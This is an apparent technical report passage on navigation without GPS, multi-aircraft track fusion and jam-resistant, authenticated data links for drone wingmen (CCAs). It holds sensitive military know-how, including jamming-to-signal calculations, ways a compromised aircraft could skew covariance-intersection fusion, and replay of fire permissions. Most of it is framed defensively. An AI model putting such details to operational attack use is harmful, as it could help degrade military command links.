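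Altitude is a more basic limit. A magnetic pattern that repeats every λ kilometres weakens by a factor of e^(−2πh/λ) at a height of h kilometres. A 20-kilometre pattern keeps 71 percent of its strength at 3,600 feet, 16 percent at 19,000 and 2 percent at 40,000. Inside GNSS's *Magnetic Sensors in Flight Tests as Alternative PNT to GNSS* cites a 2017 result with an error of 13 metres at 1,000 feet, which the researchers called a best case. The error in Muradoğlu and colleagues' trials rose to about two kilometres at 15,000 to 19,000 feet.

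Larger aircraft have also tested magnetic navigation. An Air Force and MIT team was the first to use it in real time on an American military aircraft, a C-17 transport, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MagNav project successfully demonstrates real-time magnetic navigation*. GPS World's *SandboxAQ and Acubed advance magnetic navigation* describes five months of flights across the United States by a magnetic-navigation company and an Airbus research centre, which processed the data after landing. In June 2026 Honeywell and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit flew an Embraer 170 airliner from Seattle to southern Alaska and back, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation*. That flight matters because magnetic variations are often smaller over the sea, and the Q-CTRL team had listed flight over water as still needing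 validation.

The available figures for the optical methods come from manufacturers. Inertial Labs' *VINS GNSS-Denied Navigation Performance Across Multiple Flight Tests* gives figures for image matching, and a Honeywell release in ASDNews, *Honeywell Successfully Demos Alternative Navigation Capabilities* (2022), gives them for navigation by the stars.

| Method | Flight test | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
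| Image matching | Inertial Labs: 18 flights in a Cessna 172, up to 150 km | Under 20 m |
| Stars | ASDNews: Embraer 170, 2022 | Half of positions within 25 m |
| Magnetic map, 3,600 feet | Muradoğlu and colleagues: 365 km, airspeed only | 515 m |
| Magnetic map, 15,000 to 19,000 feet | Muradoğlu and colleagues: 300 and 580 km, airspeed only | About 2,000 m |
| Magnetic map, across the United States | GPS World: five-month campaign | Within 550 m for 64 percent of flight time, 1,852 m for 95 percent |
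| Magnetic map, over the Pacific | DefenseScoop: 4 hours 23 minutes without GPS | 89 percent better than backup methods, no distance given |

The last figure is hard to use because the remaining error depends on how far off the backup was. An 89 percent improvement leaves an error of 220 metres if the backup was off by two kilometres, and 1.1 kilometres if it was off by ten kilometres. None of the aircraft in the table flies like a fighter. Hard turns change how the airframe's magnetism adds to the Earth's, and the Q-CTRL team says its system still needs testing in the violent manoeuvres of military aircraft. Work with recorded F-16 data is encouraging. Software reduced the jet's magnetic disturbance from about 10,000 nanotesla to about 15, and position errors were around 100 metres with a good inertial system and 1,000 metres with a cheaper one. Since CCAs are supposed to be cheap, the second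 figure may be more relevant.

The navigation filter handles all these measurements with the same update it uses for a radar range, and they carry the same risk of a wrong association. Matching a photograph to the wrong valley, for example, gives a precise but false position. The risk grows with time since the last good fix. If the aircraft's position has a standard deviation of two kilometres, a gate of three standard deviations extends six kilometres from the estimated position and may contain several similar valleys. Muradoğlu and colleagues suggest combining magnetic and optical navigation because they fail in different conditions. A magnetic fix good to 500 metres would cut the area an image matcher has to search to a sixteenth, and the image could then reduce the error to tens of metres whenever there was a gap in the cloud.

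## Combining tracks from several aircraft

An infrared search and track system on one aircraft cannot easily measure the distance to a target. Two aircraft some way apart can calculate it by triangulation without switching on a radar, because the target must lie where their lines of sight cross. Triangulation is one of the best reasons to spread sensors across a formation. It also makes each aircraft rely on another's measurements, and this reliance causes most of the difficulties in shared tracking.

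### What a formation gains

Suppose two aircraft are a distance b apart and each is a distance r from a target ahead of them. If their direction errors are independent, with a standard deviation of σ radians, the standard deviation of the triangulated range is about

√2 · σ · r² / b

For aircraft 20 kilometres apart, a target 60 kilometres away and direction errors of 1 milliradian, the range error is 255 metres and the sideways error is only about 43 metres. If the aircraft fly 2 kilometres apart, the range error is ten times larger, about 2.5 kilometres. Their lines of sight then meet at less than 2 degrees instead of 19, so a tiny error in either measured direction moves the crossing point a long way. Distance to the target matters more than spacing because the range error grows with the square of the distance. For a target 120 kilometres away, aircraft 20 kilometres apart would have a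 range error of about a kilometre.

CCAs could provide the wide spacing without putting more pilots at risk. Mobility Engineering's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat* describes a hypothetical mission in which one drone's infrared sensor detects enemy fighters leaving the coast and a second drone confirms them from a different angle. The article promotes General Atomics' products and gives no error figures.

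Radar also benefits from several viewpoints. One aircraft's radar may lose a target that is flying at right angles to its beam, but the target is probably at a different angle to another aircraft's beam. One aircraft can also transmit while the others stay silent and use its tracks, so the enemy detects only the transmitter.

### Counting the same report twice

Suppose a CCA estimates a target's range with a variance of 100 square metres, or a standard deviation of 10 metres, and sends the estimate to two fighters. The fighters then compare notes. If their software treats the two copies as independent measurements, it adds the inverse variances, which is what the Kalman update does:

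1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50

The stated variance falls to 50, although nobody has learned anything.

The error compounds if the fighters keep exchanging estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two parties that take turns sending each other their estimates, with the receiver fusing each one as if it were new information. Starting from 100 square metres, the stated variance after successive messages is 50, 33, 20 and 12.5. After ten messages the stated standard deviation is 0.8 metres, while the real one is still 10. A new measurement as accurate as the original estimate should then move the estimate halfway towards it, but moves it less than 1 percent of the way, so the fighters can barely correct the track.

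Copied messages are the most obvious cause of correlated errors, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, also lists shared maps, shared starting estimates and shared process noise (the unpredictable part of the target's motion). If two trackers both assume that a target will fly straight and it turns left, both estimates will be too far to the right, even if the aircraft use separate sensors and have never exchanged a message. A perfect record of which aircraft sent which data would therefore not remove all of the correlation.

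### Covariance intersection

Software that cannot determine how closely two estimates depend on each other can use covariance intersection. If P_A and P_B are the two covariances (the variances, when there is only one quantity to estimate), the fused covariance P satisfies

P⁻¹ = ω · P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) · P_B⁻¹

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that gives the smallest uncertainty. The same weights apply to the estimates. When both variances are 100, the right-hand side is ω/100 + (1 − ω)/100, which equals 1/100 for any ω. The fused variance is therefore 100, which is correct for two copies of one report because the second copy adds no information.

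The answer is the same when the estimates are independent, but in that case it is too cautious. The table compares the methods for two estimates, each with variance 100, averaged with equal weight.

| Correlation between the errors | True variance of the average | Stated variance, assuming independence | Stated variance, covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
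| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes this extra width as deliberate, because it keeps the result from overstating its accuracy when the correlation is unknown. The extra width is acceptable when the two aircraft see the target from different angles. In the triangulation example, the range error calculated by covariance intersection would be 360 metres instead of 255, which is still far better than either aircraft could achieve alone.

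Designers can recover some of the lost precision. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that aircraft exchange innovations where possible. An innovation is the gap between a measurement and the tracker's prediction. Innovations from different aircraft are closer to independent than finished tracks are. A refinement called split covariance intersection separates each track's error into a part that might be shared and a part known to be independent, and applies the cautious rule only to the first. If two tracks each have a variance of 100, and half of each variance might be shared, the fused variance is 75.

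*Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the basic method on artificial errors. As the correlation between two sets of tracks rose, with each set's accuracy held fixed, fusion that assumed independence became steadily more overconfident. With covariance intersection, the 95 percent regions contained the true state more than 95 percent of the time at every correlation tested. Simply averaging the estimates and their covariances was similarly cautious, so an air force could avoid the worst of the overconfidence without elaborate mathematics.

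The guarantee of covariance intersection holds only if each aircraft estimates its own errors correctly. Li and colleagues also simulated two mobile-phone operators whose base stations track a drone by radar. When the drone manoeuvred much more than the trackers assumed, the squared tracking errors averaged nearly four times the trackers' estimates, and the trackers' 95 percent regions contained the truth only 66 percent of the time. The team then recalibrated the trackers using the differences between their predictions and their radar readings. The ratio of actual to estimated squared error fell to 1.1 and coverage rose to 90 percent, with no clear change in accuracy. A single calibration shared by all operators did worse than separate ones when the drones each operator tracked moved very differently. An air force could have the same problem if it used one calibration for both CCAs tracking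 fighters and CCAs tracking transports.

### Conditions for a common picture

Before fusing tracks, the software has to convert them to the same coordinates and decide which ones describe the same object. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) call this sequence standard in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*. Both steps depend on accurate times and directions.

A target crossing at 250 metres per second, 60 kilometres away, changes direction by 1 milliradian in about a quarter of a second. Combining two lines of sight taken a quarter of a second apart, as if they were simultaneous, can therefore add as much error as the sensor. Software that records when a message arrived, instead of when the sensor made the measurement, causes far larger errors than clock drift. If the message took two seconds, the track is 500 metres behind the target. Clock drift is rarely the problem, since even a clock that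 drifts by one part in a million gains or loses less than 4 milliseconds in an hour, and the target moves only about a metre in 4 milliseconds.

If a late track has the correct time attached, the receiver can predict it forward to the present and increase its uncertainty to match. A message that arrives out of order is harder to handle because the tracker has already used later measurements. The tracker can store the last few seconds of data, go back to the time of the late measurement, insert it and recalculate everything after it. It can also discard the measurement, which is simpler and often loses little accuracy if newer data are good.

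Li and colleagues compared a controller that used fresh tracks with one that used only the first track, predicted forward. In runs of about a second, the controller using the old track worked with a position covariance about seven times as large. It spread its radar power more widely and used 16 to 19 times as much, although the extra power did reduce the tracking error. A fighter pointing a narrow sensor at an old track would also have a larger area to search, perhaps seven times as large.

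Misalignment can be worse than delay or noise. If one aircraft in the 20-kilometre pair has a heading error of half a degree, the triangulated range is wrong by about 1.6 kilometres, six times the error from sensor noise. Averaging many readings does not reduce this error, because it is the same each time. An error in an aircraft's own position shifts every track it sends. If spoofed satellite signals have moved a CCA 600 metres off course, it would place every target 600 metres from where its sensors detected it.

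An error in an aircraft's estimate of its own position shifts all of its tracks by the same amount, while an error in its heading rotates them around the aircraft. If two aircraft track several of the same targets, software can compare their tracks to estimate the shift or rotation and remove it. But the comparison shows only that their tracks differ, so finding out which aircraft is wrong requires a third source.

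Deciding which tracks follow the same object is called track-to-track association, and software can use the same kind of gate it applies to a single radar reading. If two tracks of one object have independent errors with standard deviations of 90 and 120 metres, the gap between them should have a standard deviation of 150 metres. A gap of 500 metres is more than three standard deviations, so the software would normally show two objects. But if one aircraft's navigation is off by 400 metres, there may be only one. Two enemy aircraft 200 metres apart would easily pass the test and become a single track. Comparing velocities helps little in that case, because aircraft in formation fly at the same speed in the same direction.

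Passive sensors can also create false targets where lines of sight cross. If two aircraft each see the same two targets, their lines of sight can cross in four places, only two of which contain a target. With ten targets at the same height, there could be up to 100 crossings, 90 of them false. Lines of sight from a third aircraft rule out most of the false crossings. Watching for a few seconds does too, because false crossings often move in ways no aircraft could.

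Aircraft can double-count evidence about a contact's identity as easily as evidence about its position. Suppose a radar-warning receiver on one CCA gives odds of 9 to 1 that a contact is hostile, and two other aircraft pass on that judgement as their own. If a fighter's software starts from even odds and treats the three reports as independent, it multiplies 9 by 9 by 9 and gets odds of 729 to 1, which turns a single doubtful identification into 99.9 percent certainty. The aircraft should instead send the evidence behind each identification, so that the fighter's software can count it only once. If one aircraft has good evidence that a contact is hostile and another has good evidence that it is friendly, a cautious design would show the pilot the conflict and withhold any request to fire. A majority vote would be dangerous because the aircraft in the majority may be repeating the same mistake.

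### Where the fusion happens

In a central design, every aircraft sends its measurements to one aircraft or ground station, which runs a single tracker. Measurements from different sensors have mostly independent errors, so the tracker can give each one full weight. In a distributed design, every aircraft runs its own tracker and shares its tracks with the others. This requires sending less data, but the same measurement may be counted more than once when tracks are combined.

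Sending tracks can take far less data than sending raw images. An infrared camera with a million pixels, 14 bits per pixel and 30 pictures a second produces 420 million bits per second. A track with position and velocity in three dimensions, plus its full covariance, consists of 27 numbers. Ten such tracks sent once a second, at 32 bits per number, need 8,640 bits per second. A central design can send detections instead of whole pictures, which removes most of the difference, but the centre then cannot find a target too faint for any one aircraft to detect alone.

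*Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) describes a system in which each drone estimates a target's position and velocity but shares only the position and its covariance, which takes nine numbers instead of 27. The receiver checks that the tracks match, then combines them by covariance intersection. Sending less data helps on a crowded or jammed link, but the receiver must then estimate the target's speed from successive positions.

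If one aircraft does all the fusing and the enemy shoots it down, the rest lose the common picture until another takes over. In a distributed formation they lose only that aircraft's contribution, though it may still be essential. For example, three aircraft might be tracking a target by infrared, with two of them 2 kilometres apart and the third 20 kilometres away. Losing the third would increase the range error from about 255 metres to 2.5 kilometres under any architecture. For a formation of CCAs, a sensible compromise is to keep a tracker on every aircraft and let several of them build the common picture.

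### The experience of the F-35

The F-35 has had to solve this problem in service, and its early test record is unusually public. *Patching The F-35’s Data Fusion Gap* (2015), a press article copied on the blog Grams Luftfartsblogg, quotes an official as saying that each jet is meant to build a picture from its own sensors and share it over data links, so that its wingmen have both their own picture and the shared one. Lt. Gen. Christopher Bogdan, who ran the programme, had called creating an accurate picture across several jets the programme's latest software challenge.

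Testers found errors even within single aircraft. *F-35 Continues to Stumble*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, says that when the radar and the targeting camera detected the same target, the computer would show two. Pilots switched off sensors to get rid of the extra target. The Pentagon's test office called this "unacceptable for combat". The duplicate target is an example of the association failure described above, and switching off sensors gave up the benefit of having several.

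Sharing tracks between aircraft made matters worse. Gilmore (2016), then the director of that office, told the Senate that detection and fusion were poor in a realistic, crowded radio environment, and that the problem was "exacerbated in multi-ship F-35 formations". Defense Update's *Missing Links in the Kill Chain* (2017) reports that one enemy transmitter could produce several false tracks and that the jets passed wrong tracks to whole formations over their data link. Tracks of radars that had stopped transmitting also disappeared from the display, and pilots could not recall them. This is a serious fault because missile battery crews often switch their radars on only briefly.

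These findings are about a decade old and concern software still in development, so they are weak evidence of how well the F-35 fuses tracks today. Little newer evidence is public. DOT&E (2024), the same test office, assessed mission trials flown in 2021 and 2022, but the released text omits its findings on combat effectiveness. DOT&E did report that new software versions often destabilised functions that had worked before, so a fusion fault can return after engineers have fixed it. A later DOT&E report states that none of the jets delivered to the US services with the newest computer hardware, TR-3, was ready for combat.

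The F-35's record is still a useful warning for CCA programmes. Its developers were combining tracks from one type of aircraft, with the same sensors and data link throughout the formation. A mixed group of F-22s, F-35s and CCAs from two companies will have different sensors, errors and software, and no comparable test results for such a group are public.

### When one aircraft is wrong

A CCA with a faulty sensor, spoofed navigation or malicious software can send tracks that are false but correctly formatted and encrypted. Message authentication shows who sent a track and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the track is accurate. Hallyburton and Pajic make the same point about attackers inside a network, who already have valid keys. The most dangerous attackers invent objects that move realistically, because trackers usually filter out objects whose positions jump.

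Covariance intersection does not protect against a compromised aircraft that overstates its accuracy, and can even help it. Suppose an honest aircraft reports a target's range with a standard deviation of 100 metres, and a compromised one reports a value 250 metres away with a claimed standard deviation of 10 metres. The two reports pass an association test with a threshold of three standard deviations. If the software then picks the weight that gives the smallest variance, it will use only the false value.

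The simplest defence is to check whether the tracker's errors are the size it expects. For each new measurement, the tracker can divide the squared gap between measurement and prediction by the variance it expected for that gap. The ratio should average 1. Over 20 independent measurements, chance alone would produce an average of 2.5 or more less than once in 4,000 times. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises engineers to treat persistent deviations as a sign of an overlooked correlation, timing error or wrong noise model. The test works in flight because it doesn't require the target's true position. However, it cannot identify the cause of a deviation, and an attacker who shifts a track slowly enough may never trigger it.

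Another defence gives each source a weight based on its record. Hallyburton and Pajic's program, MATE, compares what each member of a network reports with what the others see in the same area. Agreement adds to a count α, and disagreement adds to a count β. The source's trust score is

α / (α + β)

Disagreements can count for more than agreements, so that a source loses trust faster than it gains it. Suppose a CCA starts with both counts at 1, each agreement adds 0.9 to its count, and each disagreement adds three times as much to the other. After eight agreements the score is 0.89. Four disagreements then reduce it to 0.41. The fusion software multiplies the Kalman gain by the score or by a power of it. If it uses the score itself, a reading that would have moved the estimate 80 percent of the way toward the measured value now moves it 33 percent.

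The researchers tested MATE in simulated street junctions, each watched by four vehicles or fixed sensors. When one of the four reported objects that did not exist, MATE removed 94 percent of the error that the attack had added to the shared picture. When two of the four did so, it removed 76 percent on average. In a third test, one of the four left two real objects out of its reports. The shared picture hardly changed even without MATE, because others could see the objects, but MATE still identified which one was responsible.

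These are good results for a narrow case. The two attackers did not coordinate the false objects they reported, and Hallyburton and Pajic warn that several attackers who report the same false object would be much harder to catch. The method also assumes that the computer that fuses the tracks is trustworthy.

Using MATE in air combat raises two further problems. First, MATE has to calculate what each member should have seen. On a street, it does this by tracing laser beams to the nearest obstacle. In the air, one radar may miss a stealthy aircraft that another detects from the side, and a program that counted every miss against the aircraft reporting it would wrongly rate sound aircraft as untrustworthy. Second, MATE needs overlapping views. An air force would send a CCA far ahead of the fighters to see what they cannot, so no other aircraft could check its reports. Planners could send CCAs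 forward in pairs with overlapping views, but they would then cover less sky.

Each track carries a record of which aircraft and sensors contributed to it, and when, which is useful even where the aircraft's views do not overlap. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) proposes that commanders rate the readiness of a CCA's data as well as of the aircraft. For trust in the data, it gives the lowest-risk rating to CCAs whose data carry the tags that Pentagon guidance requires, including a record of origin. That rating is too generous if commanders read it as a measure of accuracy, because a compromised aircraft can attach all the required tags to false data. The article discusses the detection of deception separately, and with much less confidence.

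Tags are more valuable for limiting double counting and for removing false data afterwards. Even a crude record helps, such as eight bits marking which aircraft in a formation of eight contributed to a track. If two tracks have no contributor in common, the software can combine them with less caution, allowing only for shared assumptions about the target's motion. If they share a contributor, it can use covariance intersection. When the pilots learn that one CCA has been sending false tracks, the tags show which shared tracks it affected. Removing its influence is harder because the fighters have to recalculate those tracks without it, which they can do only if they have stored the other aircraft's reports separately.

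## Data links that resist jamming, interception and forgery

The radio link that carries tracks between a fighter and its CCAs also carries the pilot's orders, and an enemy can attack it in several ways. Jamming stops messages from getting through. Interception lets the enemy locate the transmitting aircraft, even if it cannot read the messages. Forgery inserts false messages or repeats old ones. Ghashghai (2004) points out in the RAND report *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations* that a jammer attacks the receiver while a listener looks for the transmitter. Defending against one of these attacks can therefore make the other easier. For example, transmitting with more power overcomes jamming but makes the aircraft easier to find.

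### What the link has to carry

In the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022), four generals described how a pilot would command a CCA over the link. The pilot would first "take custody" of the CCA, which means taking over the right to command it, and could then tell it to fly in formation. For an attack, the pilot would pick out a track, pass it to the CCA and consent to the release of a weapon. Because the pilot doesn't steer the CCA, the link needs far less speed and capacity than remote control would.

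Air forces do not seem to have published delay limits for these messages, but simple geometry gives rough ones.

| Message | Tolerable delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order, such as "intercept track 12" | A few seconds | Two jets closing at 600 m/s cover 3 km in 5 seconds, a small part of a long-range intercept |
| Track | A second or two | The receiver can predict it forward, but the uncertainty grows |
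| Status (fuel, weapons, faults) | Tens of seconds | It changes slowly |
| Request and permission to fire | A few seconds each way | The chance to fire may last less than half a minute |

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet. Suppose a CCA can usefully fire when it is between 35 and 20 kilometres from its target, and closes at 600 metres per second. It crosses those 15 kilometres in 25 seconds. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to examine the target and decide, 15 seconds remain for both messages and any repeats. Ground-based air defence is also short of time. Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026) gives 60 to 90 seconds from detecting a low-flying cruise missile to intercepting it, and identification, the decision and the launch must all fit into that time.

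Almost all the delay in a data link comes from waiting for a turn to transmit, passing through relays and repeating messages that jamming has spoiled. Distance adds very little, because a radio signal covers 50 kilometres in a sixth of a millisecond. Repetition works well for short messages. If half of all attempts fail independently, five in a row will all fail only about 3 percent of the time.

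Some orders can also come from a distant command centre. *Cockpit or Command Center*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that pilots should control CCAs over fast, high-capacity links in missions that need quick adjustments, and that command centres should direct missions that depend on concentrating forces. In one of its examples, a command centre takes CCAs away from a group of F-35s to protect a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. That order has to go by satellite or relay, but a delay of several seconds hardly matters because a jet flying at 250 metres per second takes about half an hour to cover 300 miles.

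### How much jamming a link can take

A receiver picks up the jammer as well as the wanted signal, and both weaken with the square of the distance they travel. The ratio of jamming to signal is

J/S = (P_J / P_S) · (d_S / d_J)²

P_J and P_S are the effective radiated powers of the jammer and the sender, which include the focusing effect of their antennas, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the receiver. If a fighter sends a 100-watt signal from 50 kilometres away and a 10-kilowatt jammer is 100 kilometres away, the jamming is 100 × ¼ = 25 times as strong as the signal at the receiver. That is a difference of 14 decibels (dB), where 10 dB means ten times and 20 dB a hundred times.

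A receiver can recover a signal much weaker than the jamming if the sender has encoded it in a way the jammer cannot copy. Engineers call the resulting improvement in the signal-to-jamming ratio processing gain. With 20 dB of processing gain, the signal in this example becomes 6 dB stronger than the jamming. The table shows the results at other distances for the same powers and processing gain.

| Fighter to CCA | Jammer to CCA | J/S | Signal's margin after 20 dB of gain |
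|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 100 km | 14 dB | 6 dB |
| 50 km | 50 km | 20 dB | 0 dB |
| 20 km | 100 km | 6 dB | 14 dB |
| 5 km | 100 km | −6 dB | 26 dB |

Most digital receivers need the signal to be a few decibels ahead, so a margin of zero usually means that the link has failed.

Because only the receiver's position matters, a link can work in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose the CCA flies 50 kilometres ahead of the fighter and the jammer is 50 kilometres beyond the CCA. The fighter, 100 kilometres from the jammer, receives the CCA's request to fire with a margin of 6 dB. The CCA is half as far from the jammer, so it receives the pilot's answer with no margin. The pilot would see the request and approve it but could not tell whether the CCA had received the approval, because a CCA that receives nothing sends no acknowledgement.

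Hills and the curve of the Earth limit a ground jammer's reach. It has a line of sight to an aircraft at 10,000 metres from about 410 kilometres away, but to one at 300 metres from only about 70. In the Mitchell Institute's *Battlespace Connectivity* (2024), John Venable, a former F-16 pilot, describes using this in exercises. When jamming filled his radio with noise, the only remedy was to put terrain between himself and the jammer and get close enough to the other aircraft for its signal to overcome the remaining noise. Ghashghai's analysis covers only jammers and listeners on the ground and assumes that the United States controls the air. Hills block airborne jammers less, so her results are optimistic for the kind of war CCAs are meant for.

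### Ways to gain margin and avoid detection

Spread spectrum is one source of processing gain. The sender multiplies each bit by a fast code that looks random, which spreads a signal of 100 kilobits per second over 10 megahertz instead of about 100 kilohertz. The receiver multiplies by the same code, which returns the wanted signal to its original bandwidth but leaves the jamming spread out. A filter then removes all but about a hundredth of the jamming, for a gain of 20 dB. Spreading also makes the signal harder to intercept, because it is a hundredth as strong at any one frequency and may be hard to distinguish from noise.

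In frequency hopping, the sender and receiver change channels together in a secret order. A jammer that puts all its power into one of 100 channels spoils about 1 percent of the message, which error-correcting codes can repair. If it covers all 100, each channel gets a hundredth of the power. Another kind of jammer detects each hop and jams the new channel. Link 16, the main data link of American and allied forces, changes frequency about every 13 microseconds, the time a radio signal takes to travel 3.9 kilometres. If the route from sender to jammer to receiver is more than 3.9 kilometres longer than the direct route, the receiver will have changed channel before the jamming arrives, even if the jammer reacts instantly.

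Hopping needs accurate clocks. A clock that drifts by one part in a million hardly affects a shared track, but after an hour it would be nearly 300 hops out of step on a link as fast as Link 16. Satellite navigation can supply the time until an enemy jams it, but Link 16 radios can also correct their clocks by exchanging timing messages. Venable's experience suggests that crews' habits matter too. The exercise jammers could not keep up with HAVE QUICK, a hopping voice radio, but over Iraq years later, crews had stopped using it, either because getting the exact time was too much trouble or because they did not bother. On a CCA, software would do this step, so it would not be skipped for convenience.

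Both techniques reduce capacity. Ghashghai reports that the Common Data Link, which sends reconnaissance data to the ground, drops from 274 to 10 megabits per second under jamming. At the same power, each bit then gets 27 times as much energy, a gain of about 14 dB. A trade article, Uncrewed Systems' *Data / connections*, claims that links with directional beams and agile frequencies resist jamming without losing throughput. This is plausible for the beams, which improve the signal without using bandwidth, but wrong for spreading within a fixed band, where more gain means a lower data rate. The loss hardly matters for a short order to a CCA, but live infrared video would have to stop.

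Directional antennas help in both sending and receiving. A receiver with several antenna elements can combine their signals so that those from one direction cancel out, a technique called nulling. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins demos new communication link* describes a demonstration in which interference cut off a video link and the receiver restored it by nulling the source. The company ran the demonstration, with a single interfering signal. Nulling fails when the jammer is in the same direction as the friendly sender. As Ghashghai notes, it also does nothing to hide the aircraft, because it changes only what the aircraft receives.

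A narrow transmitting beam helps hide an aircraft from listeners outside the beam. Suppose a listener could detect the centre of the beam from 300 kilometres, and the power leaking in other directions is 30 dB weaker, or a thousandth as strong. A listener outside the beam would then have to come within 300/√1000, or about 9.5 kilometres. Narrowing the beam can increase this leakage unless the antenna is made larger, and a small jet has limited room for one. Lower frequencies also require a larger antenna for the same beam width. A beam 6 degrees wide needs an antenna about 23 centimetres across at 15 gigahertz, but 3.5 metres across at 1 gigahertz, near the frequencies Link 16 uses.

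The aircraft must also keep the beam on its partner. A 6-degree beam is about 5 kilometres wide at a range of 50 kilometres, which leaves plenty of room for error, but only 520 metres wide at 5 kilometres. At the shorter range, a partner crossing at 250 metres per second would leave the beam in about a second if the antenna did not follow. Janes (2021) reports that Collins Aerospace had developed ways for directional radios to find and follow each other without GPS. Some testing before the final demonstration took place on the ground, between radios on tripods and mobile equipment less than 5 kilometres away, which is much easier than linking two jets in hard turns.

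A relay aircraft halfway along a link halves the distance of each hop, which improves the signal-to-jamming ratio by 6 dB if the jammer is equally far from both receivers. The relay can also carry messages beyond the horizon. But it gives the enemy another transmitter to find, and the link fails if the relay is shot down. Laser links are even harder to jam or intercept, but clouds block them, so Ghashghai recommends them only at altitudes above about 12 kilometres.

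### Link 16 and the stealth fighters' links

Link 16 hops among 51 frequencies and broadcasts in all directions, so any aircraft with the right radio and keys can join without aiming an antenna. Broadcasting this way lets many American and allied aircraft use it, but makes it a poor choice for a stealth fighter trying to hide. Its capacity is also small. Ghashghai puts the throughput of JTIDS, the radio system that introduced it, at a few kilobits per second, while sending ten tracks with full uncertainty once a second would take 8.6 kilobits per second. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot who hosts the Mitchell Institute podcast, says China has "a cottage industry" devoted to defeating Link 16.

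The F-22 uses the Intra-Flight Data Link (IFDL), and the F-35 uses the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL). According to public descriptions, MADL passes data from one jet to the next over narrow, high-frequency beams. Venable says it lets F-35 pilots share information across formations tens of miles wide, and that Link 16 is markedly less capable. Less is known about how IFDL and MADL perform under jamming, so the comparison with Link 16 is based more on design and pilots' opinions than on measurements.

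The stealth links cannot exchange data directly with each other. In the Project Hydra test, engineers used a gateway on a high-flying U-2 reconnaissance aircraft to connect an F-22 with five F-35s, according to Janes. A gateway has to translate between message formats, and some detail can be lost. Penney argues, however, that having several different links makes a force more resilient, because an enemy who defeats one still has to defeat the rest. CCAs would gain that resilience only if they carried more than one kind of radio, which adds weight, cost and software to an aircraft meant to be cheap.

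### Forged, replayed and delayed orders

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, but it does not by itself prove who sent the message or that nobody has changed it. In some common kinds of encryption, flipping one bit of the scrambled message flips the same bit of the decrypted message. An enemy who knows where the "approve or refuse" bit is can flip it to turn a refusal into an approval without reading the message.

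Authentication lets the receiver detect forged messages. The sender's computer combines the message with a secret key to calculate a short tag, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An enemy who guesses a 64-bit tag has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right. The tag takes up space, which matters on a slow, jammed link, but the protection is worth a few extra bytes on each order.

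A valid tag does not show that a message is new. An enemy could record a real permission to fire and send it again ten minutes later, when a friendly aircraft is in the way. To prevent this, each message can include a counter, and the receiver can reject any number it has already accepted. But the enemy could also jam the CCA's reception, record the permission elsewhere and deliver it late. The CCA would accept it, having never seen that counter value. Only an expiry time prevents this. A permission might cover one track and one weapon and expire after 20 seconds, after which the CCA must ask again. The expiry time also limits the damage if the pilot changes their mind and jamming blocks the cancellation. But it depends on the CCA's clock, so a false satellite signal that set the clock back could make an expired permission valid again.

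Aerospace America (2026) reports that speakers on an Air Force and industry panel named spoofed communications as one of the new risks of CCAs. The methods above are standard, and when implemented properly, they make outright forgery the least likely of the three attacks. An attacker would usually find it easier to steal a key than to break the cryptography.

### Keys and software on an aircraft the enemy may capture

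Commanders will send CCAs where they expect to lose some, so designers have to assume that an enemy will eventually recover one. If every aircraft in a formation shares one key, a single wreck could let the enemy read the whole formation's messages and forge orders to the rest. Giving each pair of aircraft its own key limits the damage. A formation of twelve needs 66 keys, with 11 on each aircraft, and after a loss each remaining aircraft can stop accepting the key it shared with the lost CCA. But an aircraft then has to send a track meant for everyone in 11 versions, one for each key. A shared key avoids that, but after a loss every remaining aircraft needs a new one, and jamming may keep some from receiving it, which would cut them off.

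Designers can also limit the secrets an enemy could recover from a wreck. If both aircraft delete temporary keys after use, an enemy who captures a CCA cannot use it to decrypt messages recorded earlier. A protected chip can erase its keys when it detects tampering, although a false alarm in flight would leave a healthy aircraft unable to decrypt its orders. A digital signature is safer than a shared key for giving permission to fire, because the fighter signs with a private key and the CCA carries only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

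Large quantum computers could one day break current public-key methods. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that China could store encrypted data and decrypt it later, and they give CCAs with quantum-resistant encryption their lowest-risk rating for data security. Such encryption is useful for data that must stay secret for decades, such as software that reveals tactics or recordings of enemy radars. It matters less for an order that expires in 20 seconds. Quantum-resistant methods also need more space. A signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA, an American standard from 2024, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. At 10 kilobits per second, sending it takes about 1.9 seconds instead of 0.05. A formation could use the large signatures once, before take-off, to set up keys, then use those keys to authenticate messages in flight with short tags.

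Secrecy rules also limit what an F-22 can share with a CCA, because an enemy could recover the information from the wreckage if the CCA crashed. Software called a cross-domain guard can sit between the two aircraft's networks and pass only approved kinds of message. It might send the CCA a target's position but remove any sign of which sensor found it. Breaking Defense's *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (2024) shows a suitcase-sized guard that General Dynamics displayed at a trade show. However, the receiving aircraft needs to know the source of a track to avoid counting one report twice.

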